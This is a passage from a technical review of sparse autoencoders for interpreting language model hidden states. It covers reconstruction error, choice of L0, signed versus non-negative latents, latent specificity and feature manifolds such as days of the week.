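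### What the reconstruction loses

Reconstructions remain inexact even without shrinkage. The ordinary autoencoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had an L0 of about 36 and a normalised squared error of 0.061. The one with a perceptron encoder had an L0 of 31 and an error of 0.055. The improvement is small, and both reconstructions still omit part of the hidden state.

A more direct measure of the loss is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. This measure can rank autoencoders differently from squared error. In tests on GPT-4 with an L0 of 128, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK reconstructions harmed prediction less than reconstructions from other activation functions with the same squared error. Results on GPT-2 agreed, and inspire more confidence than the GPT-4 results. TopK did not have fewer dead latents than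 the alternatives, so its advantage does not come from having more working latents. O'Neill and colleagues report that gated autoencoders are a Pareto improvement over the standard design in sparsity and reconstruction.

Greater sparsity usually makes reconstruction less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues edited a model's hidden states, latent by latent, to make its predictions match those for a different sentence. With a higher sparsity penalty α, the predictions never came as close to the target, because the dictionary reconstructed the hidden states less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite work by Engels and others suggesting that part of the error may be non-linear, so it may not consist only of rare features that a larger dictionary would add.

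### From a sparse code to the right code

An accurate, sparse reconstruction could still use the wrong directions. The argument that sparse codes reveal a model's own features takes several steps:

1. The model builds each hidden state by adding up feature directions.
2. Only a few features are present on any one token, so the true code is sparse.
3. The directions are different enough that no other code in the true dictionary is as sparse.
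4. Over many tokens, only the true dictionary allows all the codes to be so sparse and so accurate.
5. Training finds that dictionary, so its latents match the model's features.

Steps 1 and 2 come from the superposition hypothesis, though some features don't correspond to a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that models represent some concepts as circles. Step 3 is plausible in a space with hundreds of dimensions because such a space has many nearly orthogonal directions.

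Step 4 depends on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with one direction for every hidden state in the training set would reconstruct them all perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would do so whatever produced the hidden states, so it would explain nothing. K-means clustering, which represents each input by the centre of the nearest cluster, is a less extreme case. Budd and colleagues treat k-means as an autoencoder with one active unit and show that sparse autoencoders generalise it. Sparsity is therefore informative only if the dictionary is much smaller than the data and the same latents recur in new combinations.

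Researchers can test step 5 by building data from directions they have chosen. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did this in 2022 for Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and summed about five at a time, making some directions more common than others and some pairs more likely to occur together. They then trained an autoencoder on only the sums, with an L1 penalty. To score it, they found the learned direction most similar to each original direction and averaged the similarities, so perfect recovery would score 1.

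The autoencoder recovered the planted directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well using other directions. It worked for values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries up to about eight times larger than the number of planted features. When α was too low, the reconstructions were accurate but the directions were wrong. This is good evidence that step 5 depends on sparsity, and that accurate reconstruction alone is a poor guide to whether the directions are right.

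The same method gave much weaker results on a small six-layer language model. Two dictionaries of different sizes should agree if both have found the true features, but they often learned quite different directions. One of the researchers later suspected that these autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The planted data also satisfied steps 1 and 2 by construction, but a language model's hidden states may not.

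### When L0 is too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used planted features to test the effect of giving an autoencoder the wrong L0. Their smallest experiment had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features all acquired a component of the first, even though training started from the correct solution.

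When too few latents can be active, a latent that mixes two features can reconstruct the data better than one that matches a single feature, even though the mixed latent represents neither feature correctly. Suppose feature A is present, feature B accompanies it half the time, both have strength 1, and only one latent may be active. If that latent's direction is A, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, an average of 0.5. If the direction is A + ½B, the squared error is 0.25 in both cases.

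Features that tend not to occur together cause the opposite distortion. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the latents acquired a negative component of the other feature. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative Harry Potter component. Since most pairs of topics in ordinary text rarely occur together, this could affect nearly every latent in a dictionary.

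Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on data with 50 features, 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. Setting L0 to 5 made every latent incorrect, while setting it to 18 left many of them correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one given the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct their inputs at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, some small changes away from the true directions always reduce the expected error, so more training makes the problem worse.

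Lowering L0 during training from 20 to the correct 11 still produced the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. *Llama Scope* uses the safer kind of schedule, starting with many active latents and gradually allowing fewer.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to estimate it from the dictionary. Mixed latents share components, so they point in more similar directions than clean ones. In the planted data, the average similarity between pairs of directions was lowest at the true L0. They also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best around that L0, across more than 100 tasks.

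Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence their latents may well be mixtures. The estimate of 200 is rough, though. For one Gemma layer the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. A whole dictionary may not have a single right value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders, which can learn a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

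An L0 of 200 would still be sparse relative to the dictionary, at about 0.6 per cent of 32,768 latents, but less sparse relative to Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. If 200 random directions were active at strength 1, their combined interference along any other direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. Strong features would stand out from this interference, but features at strength 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from it.

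## Non-negative codes in which latents only add

In most sparse autoencoders every coefficient is zero or positive, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction, weakly or strongly, but cannot subtract it. The ReLU enforces this in the standard design, and TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders also discard negative pre-activations. Zhu and colleagues point out that the rule makes little difference in TopK, because the k largest pre-activations among thousands of latents are nearly always positive.

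Only the coefficients have to be non-negative, and the directions can have entries of either sign. A latent with direction (0.6, −0.8) and coefficient 2 contributes (1.2, −1.6), which lowers the second coordinate. Lowering a coordinate doesn't subtract a feature, because individual residual coordinates have no particular meaning.

### Descriptions built from parts

*Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) gives the best-known argument for adding without subtracting. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of data V by a product WH, where all the entries of V, W and H are zero or positive. The columns of W are the parts, and H lists how much of each part every data point contains. If the data are images of faces, no part can cancel what another part adds, so each part has to be something that real faces contain.

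PCA has no such restriction. Lee and Seung (2001) write that it "uses cancellations to generate variability", meaning that one component can add a patch of brightness that another removes. Such a component may not correspond to anything in any single image.

NMF cannot reconstruct typical hidden states, because they have negative coordinates and a sum of non-negative parts never does. Sparse autoencoders keep the coefficients non-negative but allow negative coordinates in the parts, which weakens the guarantee that latents only add. Two latents with opposite directions can cancel each other even if both coefficients are positive, and so can three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. Sparsity discourages such codes, because they use active latents for contributions that disappear from the sum.

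*Non-negative sparse coding* (Hoyer, 2002) combined non-negativity with sparsity. Hoyer later gave a reason for wanting both in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. He reported that NMF does not always split data into parts, and that controlling sparseness explicitly gives qualitatively better parts.

Another line of work restricts the network's weights. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, penalised negative weights in both the encoder and the decoder. Their hidden units were already positive because they used a logistic function, whose output lies between 0 and 1. With 196 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, the network learned strokes and dots. Its reconstruction error was 1.88, compared with 2.81 for NMF and 7.50 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Ayinde and Zurada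 (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, found that this penalty, which acts on the squares of the weights, left many small negative weights, and added an L1 term to remove them. Non-negative weights help with images because a person can view the weights as a picture, but the entries of a direction in the residual stream can't be viewed in any comparable way.

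The argument also applies to language at the level of coefficients. People describe a raincoat as a waterproof piece of clothing and leave out the countless things it isn't. Similarly, in a non-negative code, a coefficient of zero means that a feature is absent, and a larger coefficient means that it is more strongly present. Many of the features that researchers hope to find, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, have no obvious opposite, so it is unclear what a negative amount of them would mean.

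### The cheapest code for g₁ + g₂

In the example of three directions in the plane, the L1 norm makes the same choice as L0 between −g₃ and g₁ + g₂. Every code for x = g₁ + g₂ has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and its L1 norm is

2|1 + t| + |t|

The L1 norm is 2 at t = 0, where the code is (1, 1, 0), and reaches its minimum of 1 at t = −1, where the code is (0, 0, −1). An L1 penalty on signed coefficients therefore selects −g₃. If the model built x by adding features 1 and 2, this code omits both and gives a nonzero coefficient to feature 3, which is absent.

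If the coefficients are non-negative, t cannot be less than zero. The L1 norm is then 2 + 3t, so it is smallest at t = 0, where the code is (1, 1, 0) and the non-zero entries correspond to the right features.

Deleting the negative entries of a signed code after computing it doesn't work. Here it would turn (0, 0, −1) into (0, 0, 0), losing all the information in the code. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) likewise notes that, for images, the non-negativity constraint has to apply during learning so that the method finds elements that combine without inverting their contrast.

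If the model instead stored a single signed quantity along g₃ and had set it to −1, the signed code would be correct, and the non-negative code would present one fact as two features. Both codes reconstruct the hidden state exactly, so choosing the non-negative one requires an assumption about how the model builds its hidden states.

Non-negativity also affects what the encoder has to do. Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantee for ReLU encoders only for non-negative codes. For signed coefficients they use a two-sided threshold, which keeps any value far enough from zero in either direction. Their limit on the number of active features is looser for signed codes, where it grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, than for non-negative codes, where it depends on how close the encoder's weights already are to the true directions. This is probably because they assume signed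 coefficients average zero, so interference from different features tends to cancel.

### Axes with two ends

A non-negative latent can represent values on only one side of zero along its direction, but some properties seem to need both sides. If a model stores sentiment along a direction d, with praise at positive values and complaint at negative ones, a non-negative dictionary needs one latent with direction d and another with direction −d. A hidden state at +2 along d activates the first latent at 2, and one at −3 activates the second at 3.

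The pair is as sparse as a single signed latent, since only one of the two is active at a time and the L1 norm is the same, but it takes up more of the dictionary. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* how much smaller the dictionary could be with signed latents. If a fraction p of the features belong to exactly opposite pairs, H non-negative latents can be replaced by H(1 − p/2) signed ones, or half as many when p = 1. Each signed latent needs three extra parameters, which is few compared with the 2,048 entries in a direction, so the change reduces the total number of parameters once p exceeds about 0.3 per cent.

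Zhu and colleagues make a more basic objection to non-negativity, that it splits concepts the model treats as one. They cite the word-vector analogy in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests that a single direction encodes gender and that its sign matters. They also say the constraint discards half of the representation space. This is true of a single latent, but a dictionary can cover the other half with latents that point the opposite way. Non-negative sums of n + 1 well-chosen directions can reach every point in n dimensions, as the three directions do in the plane.

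### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative, AbsTopK, which keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For readings of 3, −5, 1 and 0.5 with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. They show one latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

AbsTopK can also make the mistake described above. For g₁ + g₂, a tied encoder without a bias gives readings of 1/2, 1/2 and −1. With k = 1, AbsTopK keeps only the −1, which reconstructs the vector perfectly but represents it as feature 3 instead of features 1 and 2.

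Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. All had an expansion ratio of 16, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 for Pythia to 256 for Qwen. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error in most comparisons and degraded the language model's predictions less.

They then ran six tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. AbsTopK scored highest at all eight layers on two of them. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, and measures how well switching off selected latents removes its reliance on gender. On layer 18 of Qwen, AbsTopK scored 0.35, JumpReLU 0.28 and TopK 0.26. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for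 other concepts unharmed. AbsTopK scored 0.36 there, JumpReLU 0.30 and TopK 0.31. On each of the remaining four tests, AbsTopK came first at all but one or two layers.

The last experiment used the autoencoders for steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states. The aim was to raise the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, without lowering its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. At layer 16 of Gemma, steering with AbsTopK raised the HarmBench score from 19.0 to 71.7 and lowered MMLU from 52.2 to 51.0. TopK raised HarmBench to 70.2 but lowered MMLU to 48.5. AbsTopK beat both non-negative designs on both measures at all four layers tested. It performed about as well as difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average hidden state of one labelled group of examples from that of another.

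These results support using signed latents for steering, where a user may want to push a concept in either direction. They are much weaker evidence that signed latents are easier to interpret. Zhu and colleagues left out automated interpretability scoring because others had questioned its reliability, and Wieciech and colleagues cite a 2026 audit that raised similar doubts about the two tests on which AbsTopK always led. The comparison also favours AbsTopK because, at equal width, each signed latent can replace two non-negative ones. Some gain in reconstruction would therefore be expected even if signed latents didn't match concepts any better. A non-negative autoencoder of twice the width would have been a fairer comparison.

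### Bi-Jump-ReLU

Wieciech and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using a signed version of the gated autoencoder. Its activation function, Bi-Jump-ReLU, gives each latent two thresholds, δ⁺ and δ⁻. The latent is positive if its gate reading exceeds δ⁺, negative if the reading is below −δ⁻, and zero in between. If δ⁺ is 0.5 and δ⁻ is 0.8, a reading of 0.7 makes the latent positive, −0.7 makes it zero and −1 makes it negative.

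The second threshold is unnecessary. Adding 0.15 to every reading and using 0.65 on both sides gives the same decisions, and the gate's bias can supply the 0.15. Wieciech and colleagues prove this in general and recommend the simpler version with one threshold.

They tested the design on the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In each model, they trained separate autoencoders on the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, for a total of six settings with three training runs each. Their main comparison was between autoencoders with 16,384 signed latents and ones with 32,768 non-negative gated latents, at an L0 of 64. The two reconstructed about equally well. The difference in R², the share of the variance that the reconstruction captures, ranged from −0.008 to +0.022. The signed autoencoder had a lower fraction of dead latents in every setting, by between 0.35 and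 0.82.

The dead latents complicate the claim that half as many signed latents are enough. On Pythia's MLP output, 74 per cent of the non-negative latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use, while nearly all of the 16,384 signed latents were alive. The signed dictionary therefore had almost twice as many live latents, despite being nominally half the size. *Llama Scope* trained non-negative autoencoders with few dead latents, so a stronger non-negative baseline seems possible.

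When both designs had 16,384 latents, the signed one reconstructed the MLP outputs better, with R² higher by 0.017 and 0.013. It was slightly less accurate on both attention outputs and on SmolLM3's residual stream, where it also had more dead latents. Allowing negative coefficients does not guarantee better reconstruction, either. At the larger width on Pythia's MLP output, AbsTopK, which allows them, had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the non-negative gated autoencoder and 0.74 for the signed gated one.

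### What the two sides of a latent mean

A signed latent describes a concept better only if its two sides are opposites. Wieciech and colleagues checked this on 150 latents that were active with both signs. They collected twelve passages for each side, removed all labels, and asked two language models to describe each side and how the two were related. The models' answers agreed for 135 latents, and only two of those were judged to have coherently opposite sides. One of them contrasted plural nouns for concrete, countable things with abstract plurals.

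The judges labelled 64 per cent of the latents "unrelated packing", meaning that the two sides had nothing to do with each other. The figure was 65 per cent for sides taken at random from different latents. AbsTopK latents did no better, at 59 per cent. When both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, the judges recognised a relation only 75 per cent of the time. But they correctly labelled all four clear opposites included as a check, so their errors are unlikely to be the main reason so few latents had related sides.

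Wieciech and colleagues attribute the result to the training objective. If two features never occur together and their directions have a dot product c of zero or less, the best single direction for both loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites, a quarter for directions at 120 degrees and half for orthogonal ones. Training therefore tends to pair features that point in roughly opposite directions, whether or not their meanings are opposed. In most settings nearly every AbsTopK latent was active with both signs on a fair number of tokens, though it would be surprising if nearly every feature of a language model had an opposite. A latent that is positive for one thing and negative for an unrelated one has much the same problem as a polysemantic neuron. Its sign distinguishes the two, but a person still has to interpret each side separately.

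The same audit gives little support to the idea that non-negative autoencoders split concepts in two. Wieciech and colleagues also paired non-negative latents with nearly opposite directions, and the judges found 63 per cent of the pairs unrelated.

A second experiment was more favourable to signed latents. Wieciech and colleagues pushed the hidden state both ways along a latent's direction and compared the resulting changes in the model's next-token predictions. A score of 1 means the changes were exact mirror images. Signed latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way damaged the predictions similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite non-negative latents scored between −0.38 and −0.71. This suggests that their directions differed appreciably from exact opposites, since raising either of two exactly opposite latents would be the same as pushing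 one signed latent up or down.

### One latent or two

Two opposite concepts may warrant separate latents even when the model stores them along nearly the same line. Praise and complaint occur in different texts and lead to different continuations. For example, a complaint may lead to a refund request, which has no counterpart after praise. Separate latents can have different thresholds and directions that are not exactly opposed. Both can also be active for a review that praises the food and complains about the service, provided the hidden state distinguishes the two. On a single signed axis, equal amounts of praise and complaint would cancel and look the same as no sentiment.

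Experiments on artificial data show that non-negative latents can represent signed axes if there are enough of them. Wieciech and colleagues built data from signed features and compared 128 signed latents with 256 non-negative ones. The reconstruction errors differed by less than 0.1 per cent, and both autoencoders recovered the strengths of the features almost correctly. They also placed pairs of opposite features in a plane. Signed latents merged these pairs cleanly only when one pair was active at a time. With two or more active, fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs were merged into a single latent of the right sign. The plane is unusually crowded, but language models may have the same problem because many of their features are active at once.

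Three measurements on the same language model would help decide whether two concepts should share a signed latent. The first is the angle between their directions in a non-negative autoencoder with enough live latents, since merging them loses little only if they are nearly opposite. The second is the effect of pushing the hidden state in opposite directions, measured separately in texts where each concept occurs. If the effects mirror each other in both kinds of text, a single signed latent gives a shorter description without losing anything. The third, which bears most directly on specificity, is how well a separate explanation for each side of a signed latent predicts when that side is active. The fair comparison is with a non-negative autoencoder that has as many live latents as the signed one has live sides. Neither group has made this comparison.

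## Why a latent should be more specific than a neuron

Given a short description of what a unit (a neuron or a latent) responds to, the unit's specificity is the share of its active tokens that fit the description, and its sensitivity is the share of fitting tokens on which it is active. Statisticians call these precision and recall. In medical testing, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative, a measure that is too lenient for rare properties. For example, 0.13 per cent of tokens in the training data that Bricken and colleagues used are in Arabic script. A unit that was active on all of them and on 1 per cent of other tokens would have a medical specificity of 99 per cent, but under 12 per cent of its active tokens would be Arabic.

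Their Arabic latent does far better, since 81 per cent of its active tokens are in Arabic script, over 600 times the base rate. It is less sensitive, and in a sample of Arabic text it missed five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), while another Arabic latent fired on exactly those five. Bricken and colleagues consider specificity more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity, because missing some Arabic makes a unit incomplete but doesn't give it a second meaning, as also firing on HTTP requests would.

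Sensitivity can still be high. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The averages were 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million latents. At a given size, autoencoders with a higher L0 were more sensitive.

Both quantities require knowing which tokens have the property. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) solves this by generating artificial data from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, then scoring each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. With real text, researchers need a test that approximates the property, and the test's mistakes can look like the latent's. Bricken and colleagues' test for DNA sequences excluded "TGG AGT" because of the space, although their DNA latent correctly fired on it.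 Their test for base64 also matched hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. This probably lowered the test's correlation with the base64 latent, which was only 0.38.

### Narrow, broad and mixed units

One latent in Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text. A latent can be specific to a property this narrow or to a broader one. The same latent also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which count as errors if the description is "'the' in mathematics" but not if it is "a mathematical noun phrase comes next". The second description also fits the latent's effect, which is to make words such as "denominator" more likely. A specificity score therefore depends on both the latent and its description, so a low score may mean that the description is wrong.

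A latent that fired on all punctuation would be much broader but still monosemantic, since commas and full stops belong to one recognisable category. A high specificity score is less impressive for a broad category, though. Any unit scores 100 per cent for the description "text", so the score means little without the base rate of the property.

The hardest case is a unit that fires equally often on two languages that never occur together, such as Korean and Finnish. Its specificity is 50 per cent for either language alone, but its specificity and sensitivity are both 100 per cent for "Korean or Finnish". The formulas cannot exclude such descriptions, so a person has to judge whether a description refers to a single concept. "Non-English text" does, and the unit's specificity for it is still 100 per cent, but its sensitivity is low because the unit does not fire on other non-English languages.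 Low sensitivity to the simplest description that covers all of a unit's activity is therefore a useful sign that the unit responds to a mixture of concepts.

A neuron that responds to two languages can still be useful to a network if other neurons show which language is present. Training a sparse autoencoder, however, encourages a separate latent for each language. Suppose the model represents the two languages as orthogonal vectors of equal length. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct only half of the squared length of either vector. Two latents can reconstruct both vectors completely, with only one latent active at a time.

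### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting specific latents has four premises, of which the first three condense the earlier argument about sparse codes:

1. Each feature corresponds to one direction, present at varying strength.
2. The model has more features than dimensions, but only a few are present on any token.
3. Training a sparse, non-negative dictionary on the hidden states recovers those directions.
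4. Each feature gets one latent of its own, which is active only when the feature is present.

A latent therefore responds to one feature, whereas superposition forces some neurons to respond to several. In practice the mixing is more extensive, because most latent directions involve many neurons. In the direction of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest by that measure are negative. In Neel Nanda's replication, only 4 per cent of latent directions were well accounted for by a single neuron and another 4 per cent by two to ten neurons, while the remaining 92 per cent were spread over more than ten.

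Cunningham and colleagues aim for a dictionary in which every feature of the model has a latent with nearly the same direction. Specificity also requires every latent to correspond to a single feature, because a dictionary could contain all the true directions and thousands of meaningless ones. Even a latent with the right decoder direction is unspecific if the encoder activates it when the feature is absent.

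Critics of premise 3 object that training may find directions that mix several features, or different directions in different runs. They object to premise 4 because a feature can split across several latents, and a narrow latent can absorb cases that a broader one should cover.

### Three features in two dimensions

The three directions at 120 degrees illustrate the argument when its premises hold. Each column below gives the readings when one feature is present at strength 1. Each latent has one of the three feature directions as its weights, no bias and a ReLU.

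| Unit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Latent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Coordinate 1 changes with all three features and has the same value for features 2 and 3. Coordinate 2 changes with two of the three features. Each latent is active for only one feature, because the ReLU sets its negative values for the other two to zero.

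The ReLU alone does not explain the difference, because its effect on the coordinates depends on where the axes lie. With the original axes, applying it would leave coordinate 1 active only for feature 1 and coordinate 2 only for feature 2, with no unit for feature 3. If the axes turn by 60 degrees, the values of coordinate 1 for the three features become 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU it is equally active for features 1 and 2. The latents do not change, because their directions come from the features, not the axes.

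Latents can remain specific when features combine, but they may become less sensitive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the latents active for a pair of planted features with those active for each feature alone. With ten features in the data, a pair hardly ever activated a latent that neither feature activated alone, so precision stayed close to 1. Recall fell because some latents that were active for a feature alone were inactive when it appeared in a pair. The drop was smaller with 50 or 100 features, especially in wider dictionaries.

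### The negative bias as a threshold

In the plane, every unwanted reading is negative. Among many nearly orthogonal directions, about half of the small overlaps are positive, and a ReLU without a bias lets those through. A negative bias removes most of them, as it did for the pentagon in the toy network.

A latent with weights w and bias b is active when w·x + b is above zero. The boundary, where w·x = −b, is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. If b = 0, the boundary passes through the origin, and any positive overlap w·x activates the latent. If w has length one and b is −0.6, the boundary lies 0.6 from the origin, so an overlap of 0.6 or less no longer activates the latent. (Bricken and colleagues first subtract a constant vector from the hidden state, so in their design the distance is measured from that vector.) *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) notes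 that the inputs that activate a JumpReLU latent also fill one side of a hyperplane.

How much this matters depends on the interference. Take the earlier case of 20 random directions active at strength 1 in 512 dimensions, where its standard deviation is about 0.2. Suppose the latent's own feature occurs on one token in 1,000, also at strength 1, and the interference follows a bell curve:

| Bias | Sensitivity | Specificity |
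|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | 0.2% |
| −0.6 | 98% | 42% |
| −0.8 | 84% | 96% |

Without a bias, the latent fires on half of all tokens, so it is useless as a detector even though its direction is correct. With a bias of −0.6, it fires wrongly on only about one token in 740, but the feature is so rare that false activations still outnumber correct ones. A bias of −0.8 raises the threshold enough to make nearly all activations correct, but the latent then misses about one in six occurrences of the feature. If the feature varies in strength, the occurrences it misses will mostly be weak ones. Strong interference can look the same as a weak feature near the threshold, so activations are most likely to be false when they are weak.

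Small errors in many latents also accumulate. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that a ReLU removes negative interference but keeps positive interference, so errors that would otherwise cancel out add up in one direction. In the example above, a latent without a bias has an average false activation of 0.08, which adds up to about 327 over 4,096 latents. The total for the features that are really present is 20. A bias of −0.6 reduces the false total to about 0.3.

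The autoencoder learns these biases during training. An L1 penalty pushes a latent's bias down on every token where the latent is active, until the increase in reconstruction error outweighs the reduction in the penalty. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, had observed large negative biases in several kinds of regularised autoencoder. They attributed these biases to a hidden unit's two functions, selecting the inputs it helps to reconstruct and supplying a coefficient for them. Among inputs of equal length, those that activate a unit form a cap on a sphere, and a more negative bias makes the cap smaller. To separate the two functions, Konda et al. trained units with the same activation rule as JumpReLU.

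A single latent's threshold is a hyperplane, which cannot isolate every concept however well training places it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses artificial data to compare a concept at the edge of the data, which one hyperplane can separate, with a concept surrounded by others. For the surrounded concept, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. Each of the seven excluded different neighbours, so a latent that looks polysemantic alone may be part of a specific group. Needing several latents does not prove that a concept is surrounded, because in one badly aligned dictionary the concept at the edge also needed three latents to raise F1 from 0.475 to 0.996.

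### Features on circles and curved surfaces

Premise 1 treats a feature as having a direction and a strength. This suits Arabic script better than the days of the week, which form a cycle. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues doubted that features have to be one-dimensional and suggested that some might form "feature manifolds", meaning curves or curved surfaces in the space of hidden states.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled sentence templates with different days, ages, temperatures or colours, and used PCA to view the hidden states in a few dimensions. Days formed a cycle, and colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. Templates that vary only one thing make such shapes easy to see, so the pictures alone don't show that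 the model uses them. The researchers therefore also moved hidden states gradually from the centre of one group to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's predictions changed smoothly, which is better evidence that it uses the shape.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle of seven evenly spaced days in two ways. One is to give each day its own latent. Before the bias is added, the Wednesday latent has a value of 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on the two neighbouring days and below zero on the others, so a bias of −0.7 leaves it active only on Wednesday. The other way is to use three latents for all seven days, with directions 120 degrees apart. Representing the days exactly with non-negative coefficients then requires each latent to be active on four or five days.

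The three-latent solution uses less of the dictionary but is less sparse, with an average of nearly two active latents per day instead of one. The preference for sparsity therefore favours one latent per day when the dictionary has room. Each of the seven latents is then specific to a single day, but examining them individually does not show that the days form a circle. In the three-latent solution, each latent may be perfectly specific to "day of the week" but not be well described by any one day.

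Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution "capture" and the one-latent-per-region solution "shattering". They add a third, "dilution", in which many redundant latents overlap. To see when each occurs, they planted 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents. Capture was best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active. When many more were active, each point activated redundant latents, and individual latents became less specific.

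Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder for Llama, with an L0 between 64 and 256. None captured the shapes compactly. Reconstructing a shape took many more latents than it had dimensions, which they classify as dilution. Individual latents still responded to limited regions of a shape. Some responded most to particular days. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

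Premise 1 is therefore too simple, but the argument can still support the weaker conclusion that a latent responds to one region of one feature. A latent for years ending in 7 may still be far more specific than a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean. But we can't expect one latent per feature, and a description of the Wednesday latent alone would miss its relation to the others. Latents with mixed selectivity remain a risk, and Bhalla and colleagues say they also make it harder to find the groups afterwards.

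One method finds groups of latents by measuring which ones tend to fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because latents for different parts of one shape need not point in similar directions.

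In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) redefine the latent as the product of two dot products, (l·x)(r·x). Adding two such latents can give x₁² + x₂², which is constant on a circle, whereas an ordinary latent can only divide the space with a flat boundary. They found a circle for the first digits of years and a straight-line structure for verb negation. But this product has the same value for x and −x, can be negative, and has no sharp point at which it switches on. Specificity as defined above would then depend on a threshold the researcher chooses. Dooms and Gauderis describe the method as an initial step.

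### What a latent does

Specificity concerns what triggers a latent, but the argument for it also implies that an active latent should have a consistent effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues could test this independently because their autoencoder was not trained on the model's outputs. Removing the Arabic latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Their DNA latent fires on the "5'-" in "5'-TCT", which is not DNA. This is an error if the latent is judged by its trigger, but its effect makes sense there because DNA comes next.

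A latent's encoder weights determine when it activates, and its decoder weights determine what it adds to the reconstruction. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5 (identical directions would score 1). He attributes the difference to the encoder having to avoid interference from similar features.

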